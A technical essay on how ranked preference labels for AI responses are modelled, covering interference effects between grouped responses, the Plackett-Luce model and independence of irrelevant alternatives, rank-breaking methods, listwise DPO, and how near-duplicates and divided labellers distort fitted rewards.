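In ranked groups, the indirect effect is therefore $l\,D(l) - h\,D(h)$. It can be calculated from the two direct effects, so it adds no further information about quality. In a vaccine trial, the indirect effect can't be calculated this way because the number of infections isn't fixed in advance.

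A commenter on Gelman's blog raised a related difficulty. If a treatment changes the usual order from A, B, C to B, C, A, it may have helped B and C or harmed A. Either way, B and C each rise one place and A falls two, so the changes add up to zero. The ranks show that A became worse relative to the others, but not which of the three changed.

The average change in the chance of winning is zero only when the average includes every response in the group. Suppose each group contains three drafts from the developer's model and one fixed plain response from elsewhere. If the editor improves all three drafts, each draft's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points, from 1/4 to 3/10, and the fixed response's chance falls by 15 points, from 1/4 to 1/10.

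### A response's own change and its companions' change

As in vaccine trials that fix the number of people vaccinated, the direct effect of 1/3 doesn't isolate the edit. The improved response has three plain companions, while each plain response has an improved one. Inserting the chance that a plain response beats three plain companions, 1/4, separates the two changes:

$$\frac{1}{3} = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{12}.$$

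The edit accounts for 1/4, and the easier companions account for 1/12. No group in this experiment consists of four plain responses, so the developer would need either some groups without any improvements or to rely on the choice model to estimate the missing value.

The split also depends on the order of the two changes. Editing the response while it has an improved companion raises its chance from 1/6 to 3/8, a gain of 5/24. Replacing that companion with a plain one then adds 1/8. The two parts again sum to 1/3, but the edit's share is smaller because the companion was stronger when the edit was made. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen's version of the direct effect is either 1/4 or 5/24, depending on which companions the researcher holds fixed.

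Sävje and colleagues avoid choosing between them by averaging over the companions a response could have had. In this experiment, a randomly chosen response has three plain companions with probability 1/4 and one improved companion with probability 3/4. The average effect of the edit is then

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{24} = \frac{7}{32} \approx 0.22.$$

This quantity is called the expected average treatment effect. It is about two-thirds of the direct effect, so a simple comparison of improved and plain responses would overstate the edit's own contribution by about half. If the editor instead improved each draft independently with probability 1/4, the simple comparison would give about 0.22. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) explains that the two definitions coincide under independent assignment.

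### Roommates instead of vaccines

An editor improving some responses in a fixed group is a convenient example, but few labelling projects work that way. Developers more often sample a pool of texts and decide which to show together. The texts stay the same and the groups vary, so the design is closer to assigning roommates than to vaccinating some of the people in a village.

*Randomization Inference for Peer Effects* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2018) studied how roommates' admission routes affected students' first-year grades at a Chinese university that housed students in rooms of four. Most students had entered through the national entrance exam, the Gaokao. Others had entered by recommendation, often after winning prizes in science olympiads. Room allocation was close to random among students of the same department, sex and graduation year. In the paper's framework, a student's treatment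 is the set of three roommates, with no separate intervention such as a vaccine.

They contrast this with the interference in vaccine studies, where the groups are fixed and chance determines who is treated. In the university, chance instead determines the groups, while each student's type is fixed. Likewise, a text in a response group keeps its own qualities but could have appeared with different texts.

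Their analysis depends on two assumptions. Let $\mathbf{z}$ describe the allocation of all the rooms, let $z_i$ name student $i$'s roommates, and let $t_i$ record how many of them are of each type. Then

$$Y_i(\mathbf{z}) = Y_i(z_i) = Y_i(t_i).$$

The left-hand equality is Assumption 1, partial interference, under which a student's outcome stays the same if the roommates stay the same, whatever happens in other rooms. The right-hand equality is Assumption 2, under which only the roommates' types matter. For one of the 156 men who graduated in informatics in 2013, Assumption 2 reduces 608,685 possible sets of roommates to four treatments, one for each number of recommended roommates from zero to three.

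In that department, students' grade averages were an estimated 0.31 points higher on a four-point scale with three recommended roommates than with three Gaokao roommates (standard error 0.07). In physics, the estimated difference was 0.10 points (standard error 0.18), which is compatible with no effect.

The same comparison for responses changes only a response's companions and keeps the response itself fixed, so there is no need to separate the effects of two changes. In the example where an improved response has worth 3 and a plain one has worth 1, an improved response wins with probability 1/2 beside three plain companions and 1/4 beside three improved ones, a peer effect of 1/4. For a plain response, the same change of companions lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/10, a peer effect of 3/20.

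For responses, Assumption 1 means that a label depends only on the texts in its own group. Assumption 2 means that companions of the same type are interchangeable. How believable this is depends on how finely the researcher defines the types. If the types are "improved" and "plain", the assumption fails when labellers treat a plain companion that nearly duplicates the response differently from one that takes another approach. The Plackett-Luce model is more restrictive than Assumption 2 because it lets companions affect a response's chance of winning only through their total worth.

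If Assumption 2 fails, Li and colleagues can still estimate an average outcome for each combination of types without bias, but that average depends on how the university allocated the rooms. Assumption 2 also affects how to calculate uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that random room assignment does not require standard errors that allow for correlation within rooms, whereas Fu and colleagues find that such standard errors are necessary when group members influence one another. They differ because Fu and colleagues let a person's outcome depend on exactly who else is in the group. One noisy roommate can lower everyone's grades, and one response can likewise confuse labellers about the whole group.

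Random grouping can leave some combinations unobserved. Suppose a developer randomly divides five plain and three improved responses into two groups of four. One group might get four plain responses, and the other the remaining plain response and all three improved ones. Then no plain response has exactly one or exactly two improved companions. Li and colleagues address this by fixing the number of groups of each composition and randomising within those limits. If one group must have one improved response and the other two, three plain responses have one improved companion each, and the other two plain responses have two each. Deliberate grouping can also rule combinations out. The opening turns in the Community Alignment dataset each combined one default response with three diverse ones, so they provide no data on how a default response fares beside another default response.

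Some experiments both form groups and treat their members. *Randomization inference for composite experiments with spillovers and peer effects* (Xu and Basse, 2021) cites a study that placed managers of different-sized firms in random groups and then gave some of them financial information. The paper defines a person's exposure as their own treatment together with the types and treatments of the other group members. A developer uses the same design when they put drafts in random groups and then have an editor correct some of them. The effect of a corrected draft on the others in its group may then depend on which model originally wrote it.

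A treatment can also apply to a whole group. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, researchers formed five-person discussion groups with different numbers of women and told each group to decide either unanimously or by majority. The counterpart for responses would be two sets of labelling instructions. New instructions can change the average rank of a particular type of response, such as those that admit uncertainty, but not the average rank of all the responses.

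### Where the comparison with roommates breaks down

Unlike a student, who lives in one room, a text can appear in any number of groups. A developer can show the same response beside weak companions to one labeller and beside strong companions to another, and observe several of its potential outcomes. Strictly, the unit is then one appearance of a text in one task. Li and colleagues call their two assumptions untestable with data from a single experiment like theirs, but a developer can use repeated appearances to look for violations. If a response consistently does better with one set of plain companions than with another, the types are too coarse for Assumption 2.

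Few other settings allow this much freedom to vary what each person sees. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* explains that online marketplaces often can't hide items from some shoppers without losing revenue, and that customers object to seeing different prices for the same item. In December 2025, the grocery service Instacart announced an end to its item price tests after public scrutiny. Labellers have no comparable reason to object if others see the same response alongside different ones.

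Repetition introduces the labeller as another source of variation, because a response's rank is someone else's judgement rather than a fact about the response, as a grade is about a student. If different labellers judge the same response in different groups, a difference in its rank may come from the labellers or from the other responses in each group. Randomly assigning labellers to groups makes the differences between labellers average out over many tasks, but it doesn't show why any single pair of labels differs.

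Ranks also differ from grades because they are zero-sum. The total number of wins equals the number of response groups however the responses are arranged, whereas total grades can change with the room allocation. Li and colleagues used their estimates to search for the allocation with the highest total grades. For the informatics students, the estimated best allocation housed the two types separately, with an expected total of 505.6 grade points, compared with 488.7 for an allocation with 26 evenly mixed rooms and 13 rooms of Gaokao students. However, complete separation had only about a 49% probability of being best.

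The fixed total also invalidates Fu and colleagues' proposed check for interference, which uses the correlation of outcomes within groups. For wins or full ranks in groups of four, the average correlation between members is exactly −1/3 in every dataset, because the deviations from the mean in each group must sum to zero. It is the same whether companions change the labeller's opinions or only compete for places.

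### Nearest published work

No published work appears to calculate the direct, indirect, total and overall effects for groups of ranked AI responses. In AI research, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closest, but they define the treatment as a whole pair of responses, and their reward for each response doesn't depend on the other. Atsusaka treats a complete ranking as one person's outcome, and Li and colleagues study outcomes that don't compete with each other.

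Conjoint experiments have the most similar structure, and conjoint studies of AI responses may already contain estimates related to the direct effect. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the profile's other attributes and over the competing profiles. With independently randomised profiles, this corresponds to the effect of changing the response itself. In the four-response example, it is 0.22 if each response has a one in four chance of being improved, and 0.19 if the chance is one in two. Averaging over competitors gives one number for the edit, but that number applies only to the mix of competitors in the experiment. It also leaves out the indirect effect, which requires comparing the same kind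 of response across groups with different competitors.

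## What the Plackett-Luce model assumes about a group

A developer needs a model of how labellers choose to predict how a response would rank in a group that no labeller has seen. The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model. It uses only one number per response, called its worth, because it restricts how the other responses in the group can affect the ranking.

### From Luce's axiom to full rankings

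In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. Let $P_S(i)$ be the probability that a labeller picks response $i$ as the best of group $S$. Luce's choice axiom, a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is

$$\frac{P_S(i)}{P_S(j)} = \frac{P_{\{i,j\}}(i)}{P_{\{i,j\}}(j)}$$

for every group that contains both $i$ and $j$. Suppose labellers who see only A and B prefer A three times for every two times they prefer B. After C and D join the group, both A and B will win less often, but A must still win three times for every two wins by B.

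*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, describes the axiom as the defining property of the Plackett-Luce model. The proof is short if every response has some chance of winning. Pick any response $o$ as a reference, and let the worth $w_i$ be the odds that $i$ beats $o$. In a group of $i$, $j$ and $o$, the axiom makes $i$ win $w_i$ times as often as $o$, and $j$ win $w_j$ times as often as $o$. The odds between $i$ and $j$ are therefore $w_i : w_j$, and by the axiom they are the same in every other group. Win probabilities that are proportional to worth and sum to 1 must be

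$$P_S(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}.$$

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit model. It is the only model of choice that satisfies IIA, as Seshadri and Ugander (2020) note in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*.

The axiom covers only the winner. In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett extended the rule to whole rankings by applying it again to the responses that remain. If the responses are numbered by their places, the ranking has probability

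$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_{i+1} + \cdots + w_K}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 3/6, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 1/3. The table gives all six orders.

| Ranking | Calculation | Expected number in 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 10 |
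| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 4 |

A ranks above B in 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 of the 60 rankings, or 3/5. That is also A's chance of ranking above B when C is absent, 3/(3 + 2). As *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out, an analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether a labeller ranked only these responses or a longer list from which someone later deleted the rest.

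### The same model as random noise

The Plackett-Luce model is also a random utility model. A labeller draws one utility for each response, unaffected by the other responses in the group, and ranks the responses by those utilities. The utility of response $i$ is $u_i = r_i + Z_i$, where $r_i = \log w_i$ is the reward and $Z_i$ is noise. The noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

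*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an equivalent version of the model as a race. Response $i$ finishes after a random time $X_i = e^{-u_i}$, which is exponentially distributed with mean $1/w_i$, and the order of finishing is the ranking. Response $i$ finishes first with probability equal to its share of the total worth. Because exponential times are memoryless, once one response has finished, the others' remaining times have the same distributions as at the start. Second place is therefore decided by a new race among the remaining responses, which is Plackett's rule.

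In every random utility model, adding a response C to the group does not affect whether A ranks above B, because it changes neither utility. But it can change how often A ranks first compared with B. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) makes this point about rankings of algorithms. Suppose A is a safe answer that every labeller rates the same, while B and C are riskier answers that each have an independent 50% chance of turning out better than A. A ranks above B half the time, with or without C. In a group of three, however, A ranks first only when B and C both turn out worse, which has probability 1/4, while B and C each rank first with probability 3/8.

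Adding C has changed the odds between A and B from 1:1 to 2:3, although no labeller's opinion of either has changed. A failure of IIA in best-of-K labels therefore does not prove a context effect. Shifts like this one cannot occur if the noise is Gumbel with the same spread for every response.

### The assumptions one by one

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a response's worth doesn't depend on which other responses are in its group. If a context effect breaks this assumption, the fitted rewards depend on how the developer formed the groups. Suppose A always has worth 3, while B has worth 3 when it appears alone with A but only 2 when C is also present. Pairwise labels will then favour A and B equally, while labels from groups of three will favour A by 3 to 2. A model trained on both kinds of label will estimate a ratio between these two, which depends on how many of each kind the dataset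 contains.

The model also assumes that noise is independent across responses, so an error that affects several of them, such as a misremembered date, breaks the assumption. The assumption fails most obviously for near-duplicates. Adding a near-copy of response A to the group takes wins mainly from A, but the model predicts that every existing response loses the same proportion of its wins.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that labellers fill the places from the top, or at least produce rankings as if they did. Suppose they instead reject the worst response first, with probability inversely proportional to its worth, then the worst of the rest. If A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1, both procedures give the same probabilities for all three pairs, so no number of pairwise labels can distinguish them. But under the second procedure, A comes first 53% of the time instead of 50%, and C 13%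 instead of 17%. A developer who fitted the Plackett-Luce model to the winners would conclude that A has 4.1 times C's worth, when the pairs imply 3 times.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that all labellers share one reward function. When they don't, their pooled choices generally fit no single set of worths, even if each labeller follows the model exactly. Fitting a separate set of worths to each kind of labeller requires large enough groups of responses. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses cannot identify a mixture of k kinds of labeller. With two kinds, even unlimited rankings of the same three responses are not enough to identify the mixture.

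A single model judge can also behave like several labellers. Researchers usually treat cycles in a model's judgements as noise around one order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several consistent orders often explained the cycles better.

Finally, the formula has no term for a response's position on the screen. Suppose A has three times B's worth, and being on the left doubles a response's worth. A wins 6/7 of the time on the left and 3/5 on the right. If the developer randomises the order, A wins 51/70 of the time overall, which implies a worth ratio of about 2.7 instead of 3. Randomising stops one response from benefiting more than another from its position, but it doesn't recover the exact worths.

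### How companions enter the model

Let $W_{-j}$ be the total worth of response $j$'s companions. Its chance and odds of winning are

$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{w_j}{w_j + W_{-j}}, \qquad \frac{P(j \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ loses})} = \frac{w_j}{W_{-j}}.$$

For best-of-K labels, the companions' total worth $W_{-j}$ is the model's exposure mapping, because nothing else about them affects $j$'s chance of winning. One companion with worth 6 reduces that chance as much as three companions with worth 2 each.

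A response's probability of winning depends on the total worth of its group, but the ratio of two responses' win probabilities depends only on their own worths. If A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1, A wins with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/3. If a response with worth 5 replaces C, these probabilities fall to 3/10 and 1/5. A is still 1.5 times as likely to win as B, so the difference in their rewards is log(3/2) in both groups.

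The odds formula also simplifies the results of the experiment with four drafts, in which an edit raised a draft's worth from 1 to 3. The edit raised the chance of winning by 25 percentage points beside three plain companions but only 15 beside three improved ones. In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to 1:1 and the second from 1:9 to 1:3. The edit triples the odds in both cases, as it does with any other companions. The direct effect doesn't reduce to a tripling of the odds, because its two terms involve different companions. For groups with one improved draft, it compares the improved draft's odds of 1:1 with a plain draft's odds of 1:5, a ratio of 5.

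Full rankings need a more detailed exposure mapping. B, with worth 2, has a one in three chance of coming first beside companions worth 3 and 1, and the same chance beside two companions worth 2 each. But it comes last 27% of the time in the first group and 33% in the second. Its average place is

$$1 + \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{w_k}{w_k + w_j},$$

which adds up the chances that each companion ranks above it. This gives 1.93 in the first group and 2 in the second. A researcher who uses average rank as the outcome therefore needs each companion's worth, and the total is not enough.

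The model also uses the other responses in a group to infer comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose A and B each beat C 98% of the time. The model then predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If A beat C 99% of the time instead, that prediction would rise to 67%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) prove in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. A group with one response far worse than the rest can therefore be a poor source of information about how the good ones compare.

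### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank breaking splits rankings into pairs. A rank-breaking method is consistent if its estimated worths approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, give a criterion for consistency when rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Among the pairs the analyst keeps, $i$ must beat $j$ with odds of $w_i : w_j$.

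Comparing the winner with each of the other responses meets this criterion. "A over B" enters the data only when A wins the group, which happens with probability $w_A / W$, where $W$ is the group's total worth. "B over A" enters only when B wins, with probability $w_B / W$. $W$ cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, leaving $w_A / w_B$ whatever else the group contained. *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) builds on the same property.

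The same argument applies to second place, because the responses below the winner form a smaller Plackett-Luce group. Pairing the second response with each one below it therefore also gives a valid set of pairs, as does doing the same for the third, and so on down the ranking. Together these sets contain every pair in the ranking, so using all the pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is also consistent.

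Using only pairs in neighbouring places generally biases the estimated worths. In the 60 rankings of A, B and C, C comes between the other two 15 times, with A on top in 10 and B on top in 5. Dropping the comparison of A and B from those rankings removes two wins by A for every win by B, which is more than A's true advantage of 3 to 2. The remaining comparisons of A and B favour A by only 26 to 19. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that neighbouring pairs give the right answer only when all worths are equal.

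The table shows the worth ratios that five ways of breaking the 60 rankings would produce.

| Pairs kept | A : B | A : C | B : C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Winner against each other response | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Neighbouring places | 1.37 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| Winner against last place | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Each other response against last place | 1.78 | 3.89 | 2.19 |

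Pairing the winner with the last response exaggerates every difference. The error is hard to notice because the three ratios are consistent, as the Bradley-Terry model requires (2 × 2.5 = 5). For the best-of-N data that Pukdee and colleagues analyse, the Plackett-Luce model implies that pairing the chosen response with a random companion preserves the worth ratios, while pairing it with the worst one inflates them.

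In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) establish which methods work. For each place in a ranking, the analyst must give equal weight to its comparisons with all lower places, but the weight can differ between places and can be zero. Khetan and Oh apply a similar rule to partial rankings. If a labeller puts A first, then B, C and D in no particular order, then E, then F, the ranking implies 12 comparisons. Khetan and Oh keep only six: A against each of the other five, and E against F. They drop the comparisons of B, C and D with E and F because using every pair implied by a partial ranking can give the wrong worths, even with unlimited data.

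These results depend on Gumbel noise. Zhao and Xia prove that if the noise is Gaussian, the only consistent method is to weight all pairs equally and calculate the pair probabilities for Gaussian noise. An analyst who keeps every pair from a full ranking does not select pairs according to the result, but one who keeps only the winner's pairs does. In the example with one safe answer and two gambles, the winner's pairs favour B over A by 3 to 2, although A and B are equally good. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) had already given conditions under which using all pairs is the only safe choice. Developers can protect themselves by using all pairs if they have full rankings, but not if they have only best-of-K labels.

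A consistent method can still be imprecise. Pairs from one ranking are correlated, so treating them as independent gives wrong standard errors. In simulations with ten items, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that using all pairs was about as accurate as fitting the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and faster. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that several full and simplified likelihoods converge on the true rewards, with a trade-off between precision and computing time. Katkuri and colleagues describe a similar tension in research on reward models, where the full likelihood is better in theory but pairs worked better in practice in one comparison.

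### Training a language model on rankings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model being trained writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model. DPO uses the score

$$g_\theta(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right],$$

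where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best possible model multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its score therefore equals the reward apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels whenever a labeller compares responses to the same prompt.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write the version for full rankings as the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability. With responses numbered by place, this listwise DPO loss is

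$$\ell_{\text{PL}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \left[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{g_\theta(x,y_j)} - g_\theta(x,y_i) \right].$$

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce version of DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. With more, the loss includes the other responses in the group, but each response's score still depends only on the prompt and that response. Training on whole rankings therefore doesn't relax the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

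Wu and colleagues' own method allows for errors in the ranking of a given list. They suppose that an adversary can take a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the observed ranking and give it to any other. The resulting loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\sigma}\, \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma).$$

The maximum covers all K! rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest loss puts the responses in ascending order of score. Suppose responses A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1 under the current scores, and the labeller ranks them in that order. The ordinary loss is log 3, or 1.10, and the reverse order has a loss of log 15, or 2.71. With $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is 1.26.

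In experiments, this method largely preserved performance with clean labels and helped most when the errors affected the top places. The adversary can reorder the responses but can't change which ones are in the list, so the method offers no direct protection if the developer chose an unrepresentative set. It also guards against a complete reversal of the ranking, but a careless labeller seems more likely to swap two similar responses.

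In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) replaces the observed ranking with a target probability of being best for each response. In the basic version, these targets are proportional to the exponential of a reward, so they satisfy IIA too. Wang tested the method in simulations with groups of four responses and various kinds of noise. Wang reports that listwise versions did best in nine of twelve scenarios, but they are ahead in seven according to the paper's published scores.

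*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* makes a larger change by dropping the Plackett-Luce probability and training the model to separate the responses that tend to rank high from those that tend to rank low. The model still scores each response on its own, but the score now reflects how the response compares with the other sampled responses. With two responses per group, the optimal score increases with $F/(1-F)$, where $F$ is the share of sampled responses that are worse. A response that is better than 80% of the samples has a ratio of 4. If the developer samples from a stronger model and the same response beats only half of the new samples, the ratio falls to 1. The order of any two responses stays the same, but the gap between their scores depends on the responses they compete with, which would not happen in a correct Plackett-Luce fit.

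This method outperformed listwise DPO on rankings of five responses. However, a reward model produced the rankings by scoring each response separately, so they contain no context effects, and the experiments can't show how either method performs when such effects are present.

### Testing the axiom

Luce proposed comparing the odds between two options when they appear as a pair and when they appear in a group of three. He estimated roughly that this would take thousands of observations, and the example with worths of 3, 2 and 1 gives a similar figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in the odds between A and B, a researcher would need about 2,200 labels for the pair and another 2,200 for the group of three. Detecting a 10% change would take about 7,900 of each, and few developers collect that many labels for one prompt.

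Economists developed tests that pool information across many choices. McFadden and Hausman (1984) proposed two in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The first fits the model to all the options, removes one, refits the model to the choices among the rest, and checks whether the estimates changed by more than chance would explain. The second fits a more general model, the nested logit, in which similar options can compete more closely, and tests whether a particular parameter equals 1, the value that corresponds to IIA.

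Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which the test that removes an option, and others like it, often rejected IIA when it held and often failed to reject it when it didn't. The result can also depend on which option the researcher removes. Fok and Paap avoid that decision by checking whether all the pairs of options imply the same worths. In their simulations of choices among four options, with between 400 and 10,000 choices per dataset, their test wrongly rejected IIA at about the intended rate and was generally the best at detecting violations.

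A researcher can also fit one set of worths to all the groups and use a chi-squared test to compare the predicted and observed wins. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) describes such a test for judgements of similarity. For response groups, the degrees of freedom would be the sum of K − 1 over all the distinct groups, minus the number of responses, plus 1. For example, three responses shown in all three pairs and as a group of three give 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 degrees of freedom.

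Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of labels needed to test for every possible violation grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the distinct groups. If the groups include every possible subset of the responses, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 3,200 for 20 responses and 4.7 million for 40. A violation may also affect only one group, and a test will miss it if no labeller saw that group. The required number of labels is much smaller for a limited collection of groups, such as selected pairs and groups of three. A developer who always uses groups of four has little reason to test much larger ones.

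There is reason to doubt that language models satisfy IIA. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked a model questions from an international values survey with and without one of the possible answers. In an example about the importance of family, the model gave "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which had very little probability, changed these to 75% and 15%, so the odds between the two answers fell from 12:1 to 5:1.

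*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when it added a third option that was clearly worse than one already available. Models followed IIA least well of the six principles of rational choice it tested, with scores ranging from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for a small Llama 3.1 model. The paper suggests that sensitivity to option order may be partly responsible. In both studies the models answered questions instead of ranking responses, so the violations may differ in size for model judges.

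Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, can't show whether a third answer would change the odds between those two, because users never see one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) therefore used four language models to judge the same answers in pairs and in groups of three. Some of the groups of three contained answers from two closely related models.

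## Near-duplicate responses and labellers who disagree

Closely related models often give nearly the same answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-duplicates are common even when one model writes every response, because its samples tend to cluster around a few substantive answers. Each answer can appear in several versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions a labeller sees depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people prefer, but the Plackett-Luce model treats each version as a separate competitor.

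### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used recordings of classical music, but economists usually retell it with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less often, so the probability of driving should stay at 1/2 and each bus should have a probability of 1/4.

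Luce's axiom rules this out. The odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at 1:1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options has probability 1/3. Under the model, a third of drivers would switch to the bus just because some buses were painted a different colour.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with text. The responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to a group that contains "dog" and "cat" should take wins only from "cat".

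### Two kinds of labeller

Xu and colleagues turn the example into a model of a divided population. In their main case, 60% of labellers like one kind of response and 40% like another. Each labeller gives a reward of 1 to every response of the favoured kind and 0 to the rest, then picks at random among the group's highest-reward responses. For example, the majority might like concise answers, such as A and B, and the minority detailed ones, such as C and D.

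No labeller's judgement of a response depends on the other responses in its group, so there are no context effects. But a labeller who likes A also likes B, which violates the Plackett-Luce model's assumption of independent noise.

In a group with both concise and detailed responses, A wins with probability 60% divided by the number of concise responses. The table compares this with a Plackett-Luce model in which concise responses have a worth of 1 and detailed ones 2/3, which reproduces the 60:40 split in pairs.

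| Group | A wins, two kinds of labeller | A wins, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 60% | 60% |
| A, B, C | 30% | 37.5% |
| A, C, D | 60% | 43% |

Adding a second concise answer halves A's chance, while adding a second detailed answer doesn't change it. A's chance therefore depends on how many of the other responses are of the same kind as A, which their total worth can't express. The odds of A against C are 3:2 when only those two appear and 3:4 when B is added, so IIA fails for the population as a whole even though every labeller is consistent.

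### Four fits to the same opinions

Suppose 100 labellers each choose the best of three answers, where A and B are concise and C is detailed. The 60 who like concise answers split evenly between A and B, and the other 40 choose C. A Plackett-Luce model matches these best-of-3 labels exactly if A and B each have worth 1 and C has worth 4/3. C therefore gets the highest reward, although most labellers would choose either concise answer over it.

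Breaking these labels into pairs by matching the winner with each of the other responses doesn't help. It gives 30 wins for A over C and 40 for C over A, so C's worth is again 4/3. This method is consistent when the Plackett-Luce model holds, but here the split vote still affects the result. Xu and colleagues suggest in their closing remarks that converting choices from larger groups into pairs might be more robust. For this group, the conversion would need to use more than the winner.

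Full rankings contain the missing information. With ties broken at random, the 100 labellers produce these orders:

- A, B, C: 30
- B, A, C: 30
- C, A, B: 20
- C, B, A: 20

Let $v$ be C's worth, with A and B fixed at 1. An order with C last has Plackett-Luce probability $1/[(2+v)(1+v)]$, and an order with C first has probability $v/[2(2+v)]$. Leaving out a constant, the average log-likelihood is

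$$0.4 \log v - \log(2+v) - 0.6 \log(1+v).$$

It is highest where $0.4/v = 1/(2+v) + 0.6/(1+v)$, which gives $v = 1/2$. The concise answers are now ahead, but by too much. Whenever A or B comes first, the labeller likes concise answers, so the other concise answer always comes second. The Plackett-Luce model treats second place as a separate choice between the remaining two responses, so it counts those 60 losses for C as evidence that C is weak.

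Using all the pairs from the full rankings avoids both errors. A and B each rank above C in 60 of the 100 rankings, and each ranks above the other in 50. Giving C a worth of 2/3 fits all three comparisons exactly.

| Data and method | Worth of C | Implied chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 labels | 4/3 | 43% |
| Winner against each other response | 4/3 | 43% |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce likelihood | 1/2 | 67% |
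| Full rankings, all pairs | 2/3 | 60% |

The Plackett-Luce likelihood gets the order right for this group, but not for every group. If labellers rank one concise answer and four detailed ones, the same calculation puts the concise answer on top only when more than 61.6% of labellers prefer concise answers. With a 60% majority, it would put the concise answer below the detailed ones. Fitting to all pairs still gives 60:40 in favour of the concise answer, because it ranks above any given detailed answer in 60% of rankings, whatever else is in the group. InstructGPT's reward model used all pairs, so a split like this would not have reversed its rewards.

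### When best-of-K labels reverse the majority

For best-of-K labels, the composition of the group determines the error. If a group has $a$ concise and $b$ detailed responses, each concise one wins with probability $0.6/a$ and each detailed one with probability $0.4/b$. The fitted worth of a detailed response is therefore

$$v = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

A group with two concise and two detailed responses gives the correct value of 2/3. The order reverses once there are more than 1.5 concise responses for each detailed one.

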